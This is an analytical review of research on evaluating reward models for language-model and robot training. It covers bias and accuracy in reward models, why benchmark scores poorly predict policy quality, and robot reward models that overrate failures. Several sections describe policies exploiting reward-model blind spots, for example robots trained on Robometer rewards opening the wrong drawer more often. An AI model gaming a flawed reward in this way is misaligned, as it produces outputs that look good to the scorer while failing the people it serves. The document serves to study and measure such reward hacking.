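Comparing two versions of one reward model takes less compute than retraining 25 times. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) does this with two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier version was trained on three datasets about general quality, such as how good a summary is. The later version was also trained on Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness.

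GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text in the Anthropic dataset for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were what the dataset is meant to teach. The other 17, which included eloquence and positive sentiment, were things that a reward model might pick up by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted a regression to the scores:

score = baseline for the prompt + sum of (β × feature), where each feature is 0 or 1

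They call β the feature imprint. It estimates how many points a feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version of the reward model to 2.09 in the later one, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The earlier version therefore scored harmless text lower than harmful text when other labelled features were equal, and the safety data reversed this. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, but eloquent writing still earned extra points.

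Revel and colleagues also counted how often each version agreed with the human labels. Agreement rose from 57% to 74%, so the later version still ranked 26% of the pairs in the wrong order, even though it had been trained on them. It also got 8% of the pairs wrong that the earlier version had got right.

| Order before and after safety training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human label |
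|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 26% | 74% |
| Right both times | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong both times | 18% | 34% |
| Right, then wrong | 8% | 47% |

The last column shows that where the reward model disagreed with people, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too. Revel and colleagues suggest that the two models share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the labels, and they attribute part of the disagreement to ambiguous or noisy data. But the two models could also share a bias. Revel and colleagues found that rewriting texts in a more positive tone made the reward model more likely to rank pairs wrongly, and it might have the same effect on an AI judge. Deciding between the two explanations would require new human labels for the disputed pairs.

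### Stereotypes and the wording of the test

A tester can write pairs about a suspected fault instead of studying the training data. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, converted existing tests of bias, safety, morality and ethics into pairs and scored them with 27 reward models and preference-trained policies. The five strong reward models they examined in detail all did well where the test had a right answer. They preferred the safe reply in 84–92% of pairs and the action that follows a social norm in 88–95%, without being told the norm.

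The results for stereotypes were mixed. Each item in StereoSet, one of the tests, offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical sentence to follow a short context. The reward model Skywork-8B chose the anti-stereotypical sentence in 49% of the 2,123 pairs, but only because its preferences in different categories nearly cancelled out. It chose that sentence in 57% of pairs about race and 60% of those about religion, but in only 42% of those about occupations and 36% of those about gender. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly favoured the gender stereotype and none favoured its opposite.

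A second test of the same bias can give a different result. Winogender uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun. ArmoRM, another of the five, scored the female version higher in about 51% of pairs, which suggests almost no gender bias. On StereoSet, the same reward model scored the anti-stereotypical sentence higher in only about a third of the gender pairs, the lowest share of the five. A reward model can evidently score "he" and "she" about equally in neutral sentences and still prefer stereotypes.

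Ghazaryan and Dönmez also show that a test can make a reward model look faulty when it isn't. On questions of everyday morality, the largest reward model, INF-ORM-70B, ranked only 39% of properly matched pairs correctly. When they changed the prompt to specify the kind of answer required, the figure rose to 99.6%. Another reward model, InternLM2-7B, ranked an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, as if avoiding stereotypes mattered more than making sense. With an explicit instruction to continue the text, the figure fell to about 13%. A reward model scores a reply as an answer to a prompt, so a low score may reflect an unclear prompt rather than the reward model's values.

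*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reports that, on controversial topics, the reward models it tested matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes rewarded harmful stereotypes. Adding a prompt that asked for a particular group's point of view was not enough to correct this.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that, among 24 models with published RewardBench scores, those with higher scores tended to be more accurate on the safety, morality and ethics tests (rank correlation 0.80). They also tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but not gender (−0.37). The results for race and religion mostly reflect differences between families of base models, so improving a given reward model's benchmark score may not reduce its bias. The study did not use any of these reward models to train or select a policy, so it does not show how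 much the stereotypes would affect what users see.

### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the policy

A direct way to test whether accuracy matters is to train policies on several reward models and compare the results, but this requires a measure of true quality. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use one reward model as a stand-in for the truth. They trained ten reward models on versions of the same data with different proportions of the labels flipped at random. Each took a turn as the truth while the other nine served as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, Wen and colleagues measured the copy's accuracy on RewardBench and how much of the possible improvement it delivered:

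share of improvement = (true score after training on the copy − starting score) / (true score after training on the truth − starting score)

If the policy starts at 2.0, reaches 4.0 when trained on the truth, and reaches 3.2 when trained on the copy, the share is 0.6.

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for training with PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems too harsh for correlations of this size. They more usefully observe that reward models with similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality. The correlations are also less certain than 90 combinations would suggest, because they come from only ten reward models.

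Wen and colleagues then ask what accuracy should predict in the simplest case, where a reward model's score is true quality plus independent random noise and both follow normal distributions. Let d be the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. Selecting replies that score one point higher then raises true quality by d points on average, and the relationship between accuracy and d is

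accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

An accuracy of 65% corresponds to d = 0.21, 75% to d = 0.50 and 90% to d = 0.90. With 75% accuracy, each point gained in the reward model's score would therefore bring half a point of real improvement. In this simple case, more optimisation never makes the policy worse, because d is always positive.

Some of the combinations behaved this way, but in others with similar accuracy, true quality fell as best-of-N selection became stronger. Independent noise cannot explain a fall, but a blind spot can, because stronger selection picks more of any kind of reply that the reward model overrates. Wen and colleagues created their reward models by flipping labels at random, which is closer to noise than to a systematic gap in the data. Accuracy may be a worse guide for reward models with a class of behaviour missing from their training data, though the experiment did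 not test this.

The choice of test pairs also affected the predictions. For best-of-N, accuracy was most informative when the better reply in each pair was of middling quality and the worse one was poor. For PPO, it was most informative when the better reply was among the best and the other was middling. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model has to distinguish good replies from very good ones. A benchmark that pairs good replies with obviously bad ones tests a distinction that may soon stop mattering as the policy changes. Using five replies per prompt instead of two made the predictions slightly better, while rewording the prompts made those for PPO worse.

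### Why selection is easier to predict than training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark meant to predict how useful a reward model will be. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used. Most prompts come with one correct reply and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them. The six categories include factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions, such as a request to answer without using a certain letter. Another category has questions with several right answers, to check that a reward model does not score one right answer much higher than another. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench, and the best averaged 84.1%.

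Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in use. They generated 16 replies to each prompt in seven standard tests, most of them in mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, and then took the reply that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen replies was 0.87. A program can check the answers in most of the seven tests, so the outcome is largely independent of the reward models. But for the same reason, the result concerns competence more than harmful or manipulative behaviour.

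Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. RewardBench 2 helped to identify poor reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on it all produced similarly good policies, which averaged around 60 on the nine tests.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which Malik and colleagues had built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, did much worse and often failed to improve the policy at all. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 share a base model but differ in their later training. Performance also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different sets of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a leaderboard's top reward model to their own model, rather than download that reward model. The gap remained when they tried a different KL penalty.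 They tested only reward models that used the same tokenizer as the policy, so the effect could be different for less closely related models.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation of why accuracy is not enough for training. Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks replies, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. They measure this by the reward variance, which for a given prompt x is

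Var = ½ × E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

where y and y′ are two replies drawn independently from the policy. If all the replies that the policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, training has little reason to favour one over another, even if the tiny differences are all in the right direction.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3), where Var is the variance of the reward across the policy's replies. Suppose one reward model scores three replies 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52. The two models have the same accuracy, but the second has 625 times less variance, so its lower bound on training time is about 8.5 times as high. Because the variance depends on which replies the policy is likely to give, they also prove that a reward model can work well for training one policy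 and badly for another. This could explain the effect of shared lineage in RewardBench 2, though neither paper tests the connection.

Best-of-N sampling does not have this problem because it only picks the reply with the highest score. With a perfectly accurate reward model, that is always the best of the N replies, however small the differences in score.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with ArmoRM as the stand-in for true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own replies and replies from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a sixth with perfect accuracy and low variance by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six.

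| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on dataset replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's replies | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on dataset replies | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed scores improved the policy significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models did better than ArmoRM, which has a variance of only 0.26 for this policy. But with longer training, the true quality of policies trained on the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

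After one pass, the improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset replies. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, because Razin and colleagues deliberately included a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance. They note that other selections of reward models could give a different relationship. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94.

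A reward model with high variance can still be confidently wrong. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increases in its own score, but it was inaccurate and true quality did not rise to match. A reward model that gives very high scores to faulty outputs in its blind spot would also have high variance, and the policy would quickly learn the fault.

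Using ArmoRM as the ground truth limits what such experiments can reveal. In the tests by Ghazaryan and Dönmez, ArmoRM favoured gender stereotypes. If a policy learned to produce them, an evaluation based on ArmoRM could count this as an improvement. Wen and colleagues' design has the same limitation, since all ten of their reward models started from the same language model and learned from versions of the same data.

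### Human votes as the outcome

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained policies instead. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the top-scoring reply with a lower-ranked one, then trained the policy on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no further scoring. They put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two anonymous replies, and collected 12,190 votes.

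The starting model had a rating of 1178. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, produced a policy rated 1216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the starting model. Four of the nine reward models produced policies rated slightly below the starting model, though the differences were within the margin of error. One of the four was Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest reward model in the study. Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, so a good benchmark score did not guarantee a better policy. Among these nine, RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the human ratings.

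Frick and colleagues compared many alternative measures to see which would have predicted the ratings. Simple accuracy on human preferences worked better than more elaborate statistics. It worked best, with a correlation of up to 0.80, when they judged each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category during training. This agrees with the theory of blind spots, but the comparison included only nine reward models, so a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.96. Choosing the best of many measures also tends to overstate how well that measure predicts.

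The evaluation is independent of the reward models in that people voted without knowing which policy they were judging, but it is less independent of the benchmark. The preference pairs that predicted the ratings also came from Chatbot Arena, as did most of the training prompts, so the evaluation and the benchmark both reflect the tastes of the site's users. Frick was also the lead author of the report on Athene, the family of reward models that took the first two places.

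Tests on fixed examples can also reveal specific faults that human votes miss. InternLM2-7B-Reward came third in the human ratings, but in a test with correct and incorrect programs, it scored the correct one higher only 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

Ma, Gao and colleagues extended this work to individual preferences in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026). They had a language model write two replies to each of 2,830 questions, one following a list of what the particular user wanted and the other deliberately ignoring it. Human raters gave both replies high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on a five-point scale for meeting the user's wishes, the first averaged about 4.9 and the second about 1.5. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the reply that suited the user in 72–76% of pairs, depending on the topic. In the main test, the reward models had no information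 about the user, so part of the shortfall reflects missing information rather than poor judgement.

Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts the results of both best-of-N sampling and PPO much better than earlier personalisation benchmarks. However, they grade the resulting replies with the same lists of user wishes that they used to create the test pairs, which should make the results easier to predict. Their finding shows that accuracy is informative when the test matches the intended use, but an error in the lists would affect both the benchmark and the grades.

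### Errors that appear only under optimisation

Fixed examples are good for confirming a suspected error. If a reward model consistently prefers the stereotypical sentence across several wordings of the prompt, the error is present whether or not a policy ever exploits it. Developers can easily reuse the pairs to check whether new training data has removed the error, as the change in the imprint of harmlessness illustrates. Automated searches can find errors that nobody had thought of.

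It is harder to predict from fixed examples which errors a policy will exploit. Suppose the starting policy produces a bad reply once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it two points above everything else. A test with 500 pairs of ordinary replies would contain about one such reply, too few to affect accuracy noticeably. Best-of-16 sampling would raise the share of bad replies from 0.1% to only 1.6%, because most sets of 16 candidates would not include one. But under the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, the share would reach 29% at 1/β = 3 and 96% at 1/β = 5.

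The accuracy of real reward models can depend heavily on where the replies come from. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained only on dataset replies judged 76% of pairs of such replies correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy it was supposed to train. The benchmark by Frick and colleagues partly addresses this problem by taking 32 replies by the same model to one prompt and testing whether the reward model's highest-scoring reply gets better or worse as the number of candidates grows. On programming problems, many reward models started to choose worse answers as the number increased. This test reveals some overoptimisation without any training, but only among replies that the unmodified model already gives fairly often.

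Sampling replies from the starting policy doesn't fully solve the problem either. Wen and colleagues found that it did not consistently improve their predictions, and replies too rare to appear in the sample can become common during training. Which errors become common depends on the starting policy, the prompts and the strength of training as well as the reward model, so two developers could use the same reward model, with the same benchmark results, and end up with policies that fail in different ways.

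## Tests of robot reward models on recorded executions

Developers who suspect a blind spot in a language reward model can generate thousands of bad replies and score them the same day. But a robot has to perform each failure, and Tian and colleagues argue that this leaves robot reward models with too few examples of bad behaviour. Recordings of failed attempts offer a way to find what these models miss.

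### Why robot data contain few failures

Each robot attempt takes time, someone has to reset the scene afterwards, and a bad attempt can damage the robot or its surroundings. An evaluator can judge a language model's reply as soon as it is generated, but a robot policy outputs movements, and usually the only reliable way to learn their results is to run them on a robot.

Robot failures seldom reach public datasets, because most policies learn by imitating experts and the people who assemble the data filter out mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) draws on 14 public sources, in which the failure rate depends heavily on who controls the robot. In RH20T, where people operated the robots remotely, 838 of the 12,471 usable recordings (7%) were failures. In PhAIL, where a learned policy was in control, 493 of 524 attempts (94%) failed. A reward model trained on recordings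 of human-operated robots may have to score attempts by a learned policy.

### Substitutes for real failures

Developers have found several ways to train a robot reward model without real failures. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, considered failures too burdensome to collect and made artificial ones by playing successful videos backwards. From a 100-frame video of a robot lifting a cup, their program might take the first 60 frames and then run 20 of them in reverse, so that the robot seems to lose the cup. The target for the reward model rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. The reward model also sees videos paired with the instruction for a different task, and there the target is 0 throughout. (Tian and colleagues write the method more simply, with a target of 0 for every artificial failure.)

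*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward model trained on reversed videos as examples of failure may learn to recognise the reversal instead, because a real dropped object falls forward in time. Some developers cut successful videos short, which teaches the model that an unfinished task earns partial credit. Others change the instruction, which teaches it to notice when the robot is doing a different task. None of these edits adds a collision to a recording that had none.

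GVL, the second of the three reward models that Tian and colleagues tested, needs no robot training data. It gives the frames of a video, in random order, to a general vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, and prompts the model to rate how complete the task is in each one. The random order prevents the model from simply giving later frames higher scores. Tian and colleagues argue that the web data used to train such models does not show which robot behaviours people would penalise, although it probably includes accidents.

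The third model, Dopamine, is a vision-language model fine-tuned on progress labels. It compares the current camera images with a picture of the finished task. Tian and colleagues argue that such labels favour any behaviour that seems to get closer to the goal, however clumsy or unsafe.

### Agreement with the people who ran the robots

Tian and colleagues took their human judgements from RoboArena, a network of seven universities that use the same type of robot arm. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how an evaluator runs two policies one after the other from nearly the same starting conditions. Evaluators made 612 such comparisons and then ran the five remaining policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs, which gave a full ranking for checking the paired comparisons. The paired comparisons reproduced this ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed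 tasks did, although they had the advantage of using the same tasks as the full ranking.

Tian and colleagues selected 723 tasks from RoboArena's data, each with two to six runs. They added up each reward model's scores over the frames of a run, then took every pair of runs that had different scores from the evaluator. Agreement is the share of these pairs for which the reward model's totals and the evaluator's scores give the same order, so guessing would give 0.5.

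On the 427 pick-and-place tasks, the three reward models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement fell to the low to mid 60s for reorienting objects and for pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. The pouring and tool-use results are less certain because they come from only 30 and 47 tasks, respectively.

These figures are weaker evidence about safety than they may seem. Atreya and colleagues asked evaluators to base the 0–100 score on the furthest progress the robot made. Evaluators regularly gave two runs the same score but clearly preferred one, for instance because the robot moved more confidently. Tian and colleagues' measure leaves out such ties, so it mostly tests whether a reward model can measure how far the robot got. Summing scores over frames could also favour slow runs, unless all runs are first reduced to the same number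 of frames.

The evidence on safety and quality comes mainly from individual videos. In the lid-and-bowl case, which Tian and colleagues filmed on their own robot, the instruction told the robot not to hit the bowl, so the reward models' input included this rule. In a second video, a robot told to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate spilled some outside the plate. The scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising during the spill.

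Tian and colleagues conclude that the reward models are systematically too generous. Rankings can't establish this because they show only relative scores. FailBench, in which vision-language models judge whether an attempt succeeded, gives more direct evidence. Its 30 scripted kitchen episodes all end in failure, but Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 13 models overall, labelled only 40% of them as failures in one run and 57% in another.

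In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 used a scale of 1 to 5 to grade two attempts to open a drawer. It gave a 5 to a robot that collapsed beside the handle and left the drawer closed, and a 2 to one that pulled the drawer open.

### Showing a reward model past failures

If missing failures are the cause, adding examples of them should help. Tian and colleagues tested this with GVL because they could add examples to its prompt without retraining. They first gave it written descriptions of how robots tend to fail at each task, summarised by a language model from the RoboArena evaluators' comments. This barely changed GVL's agreement with people.

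Adding images from real failed runs improved accuracy by about 8% on pick-and-place and push-and-pull tasks, where failures tend to be obvious, such as grasping the wrong object. The images did not help enough on harder tasks, so for those Tian and colleagues also supplied a reward for each moment of a failed run. RoboArena has no such labels, so they had GVL score a pair of runs ten times, kept a set of scores whose totals matched the evaluator's preference, and used the scores for the worse run as the example. Accuracy on pouring and tool use rose by about 10%. In one video the robot dropped a whiteboard wiper, and GVL lowered its score at that moment only when it had an example with scores for each moment.

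Even after this gain, GVL's accuracy on tool use was at most about 0.72, no better than the weakest reward model had achieved on pick-and-place without help. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the trial shows what happens when a developer already knows how a task goes wrong, which is not the case with an unsuspected blind spot. All three conditions used failures, so part of the gain might come from seeing any scored run of the same task.

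Training a reward model on many failures is more effective than putting a few examples in a prompt, but it can make the model worse if the failures aren't varied enough. Navasardyan and colleagues tested five models that developers had fine-tuned to detect robot failures. All five did worse than the general models they started from, though in two cases the difference was negligible. One of the five, RoboFAC, correctly identified all 30 failures in its part of the benchmark, but it also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its published accuracy of 81% came from a test set in which 80% of the attempts were failures, so a model that always answered "failure" would have scored 80%.

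A developer could instead have the reward model report when it is uncertain, but Tian and colleagues object that this would also require data from failed runs. A false positive is a failed run that gets a high score, and the rate of false positives can't be estimated from successful runs alone.

### Scores that follow the clock

Robotics researchers often test a reward model by its value-order correlation, which measures how closely its scores follow the order of the frames in a successful video. A correlation of 1 means the score rises steadily from start to finish. Tian and colleagues rejected this measure because a robot can make steady progress while doing damage. The rising scores in the lid-and-bowl video would have a high correlation, even though the score should have dropped at the collision.

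Liang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a control that ignores the video and outputs only the elapsed time. Its value-order correlation is 1.000, higher than that of any real reward model. To separate progress from the passage of time, they built RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos in which five types of robot, controlled by learned policies, attempt 52 tasks. Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of a task. Rules then converted these marks into a reference score that falls when the robot loses progress it had made.

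The test covered 27 evaluators: 19 specialised robot reward models, seven general vision-language models and one model that returns probabilities for fixed answers. For each one-second step in which the reference score changed, the test checked whether the evaluator's score moved in the same direction. Only 1,702 of the 17,381 changes were falls, so always predicting a rise would be right 90% of the time.

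The F1 score for falls is a more informative measure. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of reported falls that are real, and recall, the share of real falls that the evaluator reports. A rule that always reports a fall would score 0.18. The best specialised reward model with a single camera, VLAC-Cut, scored 0.27, and the best general model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.37. RoboReward had a value-order correlation of 0.81 but an F1 score for falls of only 0.07, partly because its whole-number grades from 1 to 5 are too coarse to register most changes.

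On 131 runs where the robot lost progress or didn't finish, the scores from 17 of the 27 evaluators usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task, though the differences were mostly small.

### Four kinds of misleading progress

Liang and colleagues grouped some of the videos into four suites that each separate success from something that usually accompanies it. The table gives the F1 score for all the falls in each suite. The two general models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, received each video as a sequence of frames. GVL ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash here, whereas Tian and colleagues ran it on GPT-5.

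| Evaluator | Motion without effect | Broken constraint | Achievement later lost | Decisive view missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| GVL | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Dopamine (8B) | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Robometer | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
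| RoboReward | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The first suite includes videos of robots that wipe a table with an empty gripper or press a switch that doesn't flip. In one video, a robot makes a watering motion but no water reaches the plant. Six of the nine evaluators that Liang and colleagues plotted for this video kept or raised their scores after the failed watering.

In the second suite, the robot may grasp, carry and release an object well but put it in the wrong place. This was the hardest suite, and 19 of 26 evaluators did worse overall than the rule that always reports a rise. In the benchmark, 54 falls follow a placement at a wrong destination. The general models caught at most 6% of these when they saw the whole video as a sequence, and between 4% and 35% when they compared two frames at a time. Some specialised reward models did better, but none caught more than half. The general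 models were much better at noticing drops, which look like setbacks even to someone who hasn't read the instruction.

Liang and colleagues also checked how many failed runs received a final score at least as high as the median for completed runs of the same task. Across the 34 failed runs in the first two suites, the share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% for Robometer, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B. VLAC-Cut's share was this high even though it was the best specialised reward model at detecting falls with one camera.

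Evaluators' scores responded more clearly when a robot lost something it had already achieved. In one video, the robot puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over. Five of nine evaluators dropped their scores almost to zero, but the scores from VLAC-Cut and PRIMO-R1 ended higher than before. Across 66 such losses, a newer 8B version of Dopamine detected 68%, Robometer 55%, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. All 66 came from seven runs, so these percentages could change considerably with other videos.

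In the fourth suite, Liang and colleagues compared views that showed enough of a run to judge it with views of the same run that didn't. With the poorer view, 24 of 26 evaluators detected rises and falls less accurately. When comparing two frames from 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task, six of the seven general models still reported progress in 55% to 99% of the changes. But the prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as an answer, with no option for "can't tell".

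Many of the same evaluators were good at choosing among finished runs. In 28 tasks where some runs got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete run 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Liang and colleagues found that 93% of the runs in RoboReward's top-scoring tenth were fully complete, compared with 47% of a random selection. A developer could therefore reasonably use RoboReward to filter recordings, even though its score rarely falls when a robot makes a mistake.

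### Whether the cameras are to blame

Robot reward models usually receive only camera images, without touch, force or sound. Tian and colleagues consider the objection that these missing signals, rather than a shortage of failures in the training data, explain the models' mistakes. They reply that people judged the same behaviour accurately without those signals.

The reply is not fully convincing for RoboArena, because its human evaluators set up the scenes and ran the robots. They could have heard a collision or seen a spill that the cameras missed. Their judgement was also correct by definition, because it set the answer that the reward models were scored against. RRM-Bench-1K supports the reply better, since its annotators worked from the recordings and Liang and colleagues excluded effects that could not be established from any camera. Those annotators could see that an object had gone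 to the wrong place, while the evaluators being tested missed at least half of such cases. The comparison is still not quite equal, because the annotators could use all the cameras and most of the evaluators being tested saw one view at a time.

The objection is stronger when success depends on contact. In FailBench, the best model averaged 0.77 in balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracies on successes and failures. On assembly tasks, where a part may stop just short of its socket, no model exceeded 0.60. Four of the sources include force or audio recordings, but Navasardyan and colleagues did not give these to the models, so it is unclear how much the recordings would help.

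Models sometimes missed information that was in the images. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash first find the part of the image that would show whether the robot had succeeded, then judge a cropped version. Its average score rose from 0.773 to 0.797, although it reached only 0.591 on assembly. In one failed attempt to put grapes in a box, the grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera but were clearly on the table from two others. Gemma-4-31B was given all three views and still judged the attempt a success.

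Extra cameras helped some of the reward models in RRM-Bench-1K, including all four versions of Dopamine. Poor visibility therefore seems to cause some of the errors, especially those involving contact or a hidden object. But poor visibility does not easily explain why a reward model raises its score when a robot visibly puts something in the wrong basket.

### Recorded failures and failures under training

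The policies in RoboArena and RRM-Bench-1K acted in closed loop, so their mistakes are real rather than created by editing successful videos. But these studies did not train any policy against the reward models they tested.

The harm from a wrong score also depends on the rest of the training signal. Zhang and colleagues, for example, add a bonus to ReWind's reward when a human supervisor confirms success. A robot that spilled the nuts would miss the bonus if the supervisor counted the spill as a failure, but one that hit the bowl and still got the lid onto the table might receive it.

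Training could also change which failures are common. In RRM-Bench-1K, about 92% of the falls came from failed attempts, drops and bad releases, and only 3% from placements at a wrong destination. An evaluator that detects drops but not wrong destinations can therefore do fairly well on the benchmark overall. Training a policy on its scores would discourage drops but do little to discourage wrong destinations, which could then make up a larger share of the policy's failures. The wrong-object errors in Luo and colleagues' training runs are similar.

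## Experiments that train robots against a reward model and measure the result separately

Three recent studies trained robot policies on learned rewards, rather than only scoring recordings, and measured the results by other means. Two mainly measured how often the robot succeeded. CriticHack, by Luo and colleagues, also counted how often the robot acted on the wrong object.

### Training runs that measured success

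Liang, Lin and colleagues point out in their survey that a trained policy's success depends on the reward model, the learning algorithm and the control system. An experiment therefore needs a comparison in which only the reward changes. *RoboReward* describes such an experiment on a real robot arm with two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling out a drawer. Each run started from the same policy and used rewards from a person, RoboReward-8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

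On the monkey task, success rose from 5% to 75% with the person's rewards, 50% with RoboReward's and 10% with Gemini's. On the drawer task, it rose from 10% to 90%, 80% and 45% respectively. With 20 trials per policy, chance could explain the gaps between the person and RoboReward, but probably not Gemini's lower result on the monkey task. Gemini's error on recorded attempts was also larger than RoboReward's. In simulation, the same team trained policies with several versions of a reward model and found that versions with smaller errors on held-out recordings produced more successful policies (correlation 0.83).

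In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to take a bowl out of a cluttered dish rack and put it on the table. Its starting policy, a general robot model called π0, succeeded 20% of the time. After about 40 minutes of practice, success reached 85% with Robometer's rewards and 55% with RoboReward-4B's.

The reward model also ended an attempt when it classified the task as complete. RoboReward did this 51 times during training and was wrong 45 times, often because the robot had picked up some other object. Robometer did it 18 times, and all 18 classifications were correct. The policy lost up to one point for each step before the task was classified as complete, so a false success removed the penalties for all the remaining steps.

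In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. RoboReward's score was often the maximum when the corn landed near the pot, which moved the robot on to the lid step. The success rate stayed at 20%, and the trained policy often dropped the corn elsewhere in the rack. With Robometer, the success rate rose to 70%.

On the bowl task, the policy's success rate rose by 35 percentage points under RoboReward, even though about seven in eight of the reward model's success labels were false. A rising success rate is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is accurate. It also doesn't show how often the trained policy still picks up the wrong object.

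### How CriticHack separates the reward from the measurement

Luo and colleagues instructed a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 mm open. It counted as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. The remaining attempts counted as "other failures", and in most of them the robot made little progress.

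The labels come from the simulator's record, while Robometer receives only the instruction and eight images from a camera that the policy does not use. It outputs the probability that the robot has succeeded, which is used as the reward. Robometer's weights stay fixed throughout.

The policy is a diffusion policy, which refines random noise in several steps into a short sequence of movements. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. Each training run then used PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, or 5,040 attempts.

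The control runs differed only in the reward, which was the distance the middle drawer had opened divided by 54 mm. Luo and colleagues tested every policy from the same 512 random starting conditions.

The partly open upper drawer makes this mistake easy. Luo and colleagues also chose this layout from twelve candidates because the starting policy succeeded on it sometimes but not too often. The design is good for comparing rewards, but it does not measure how often robots open the wrong drawer in ordinary use.

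### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points. Most have a 95% interval of about 3 to 5 points either way.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
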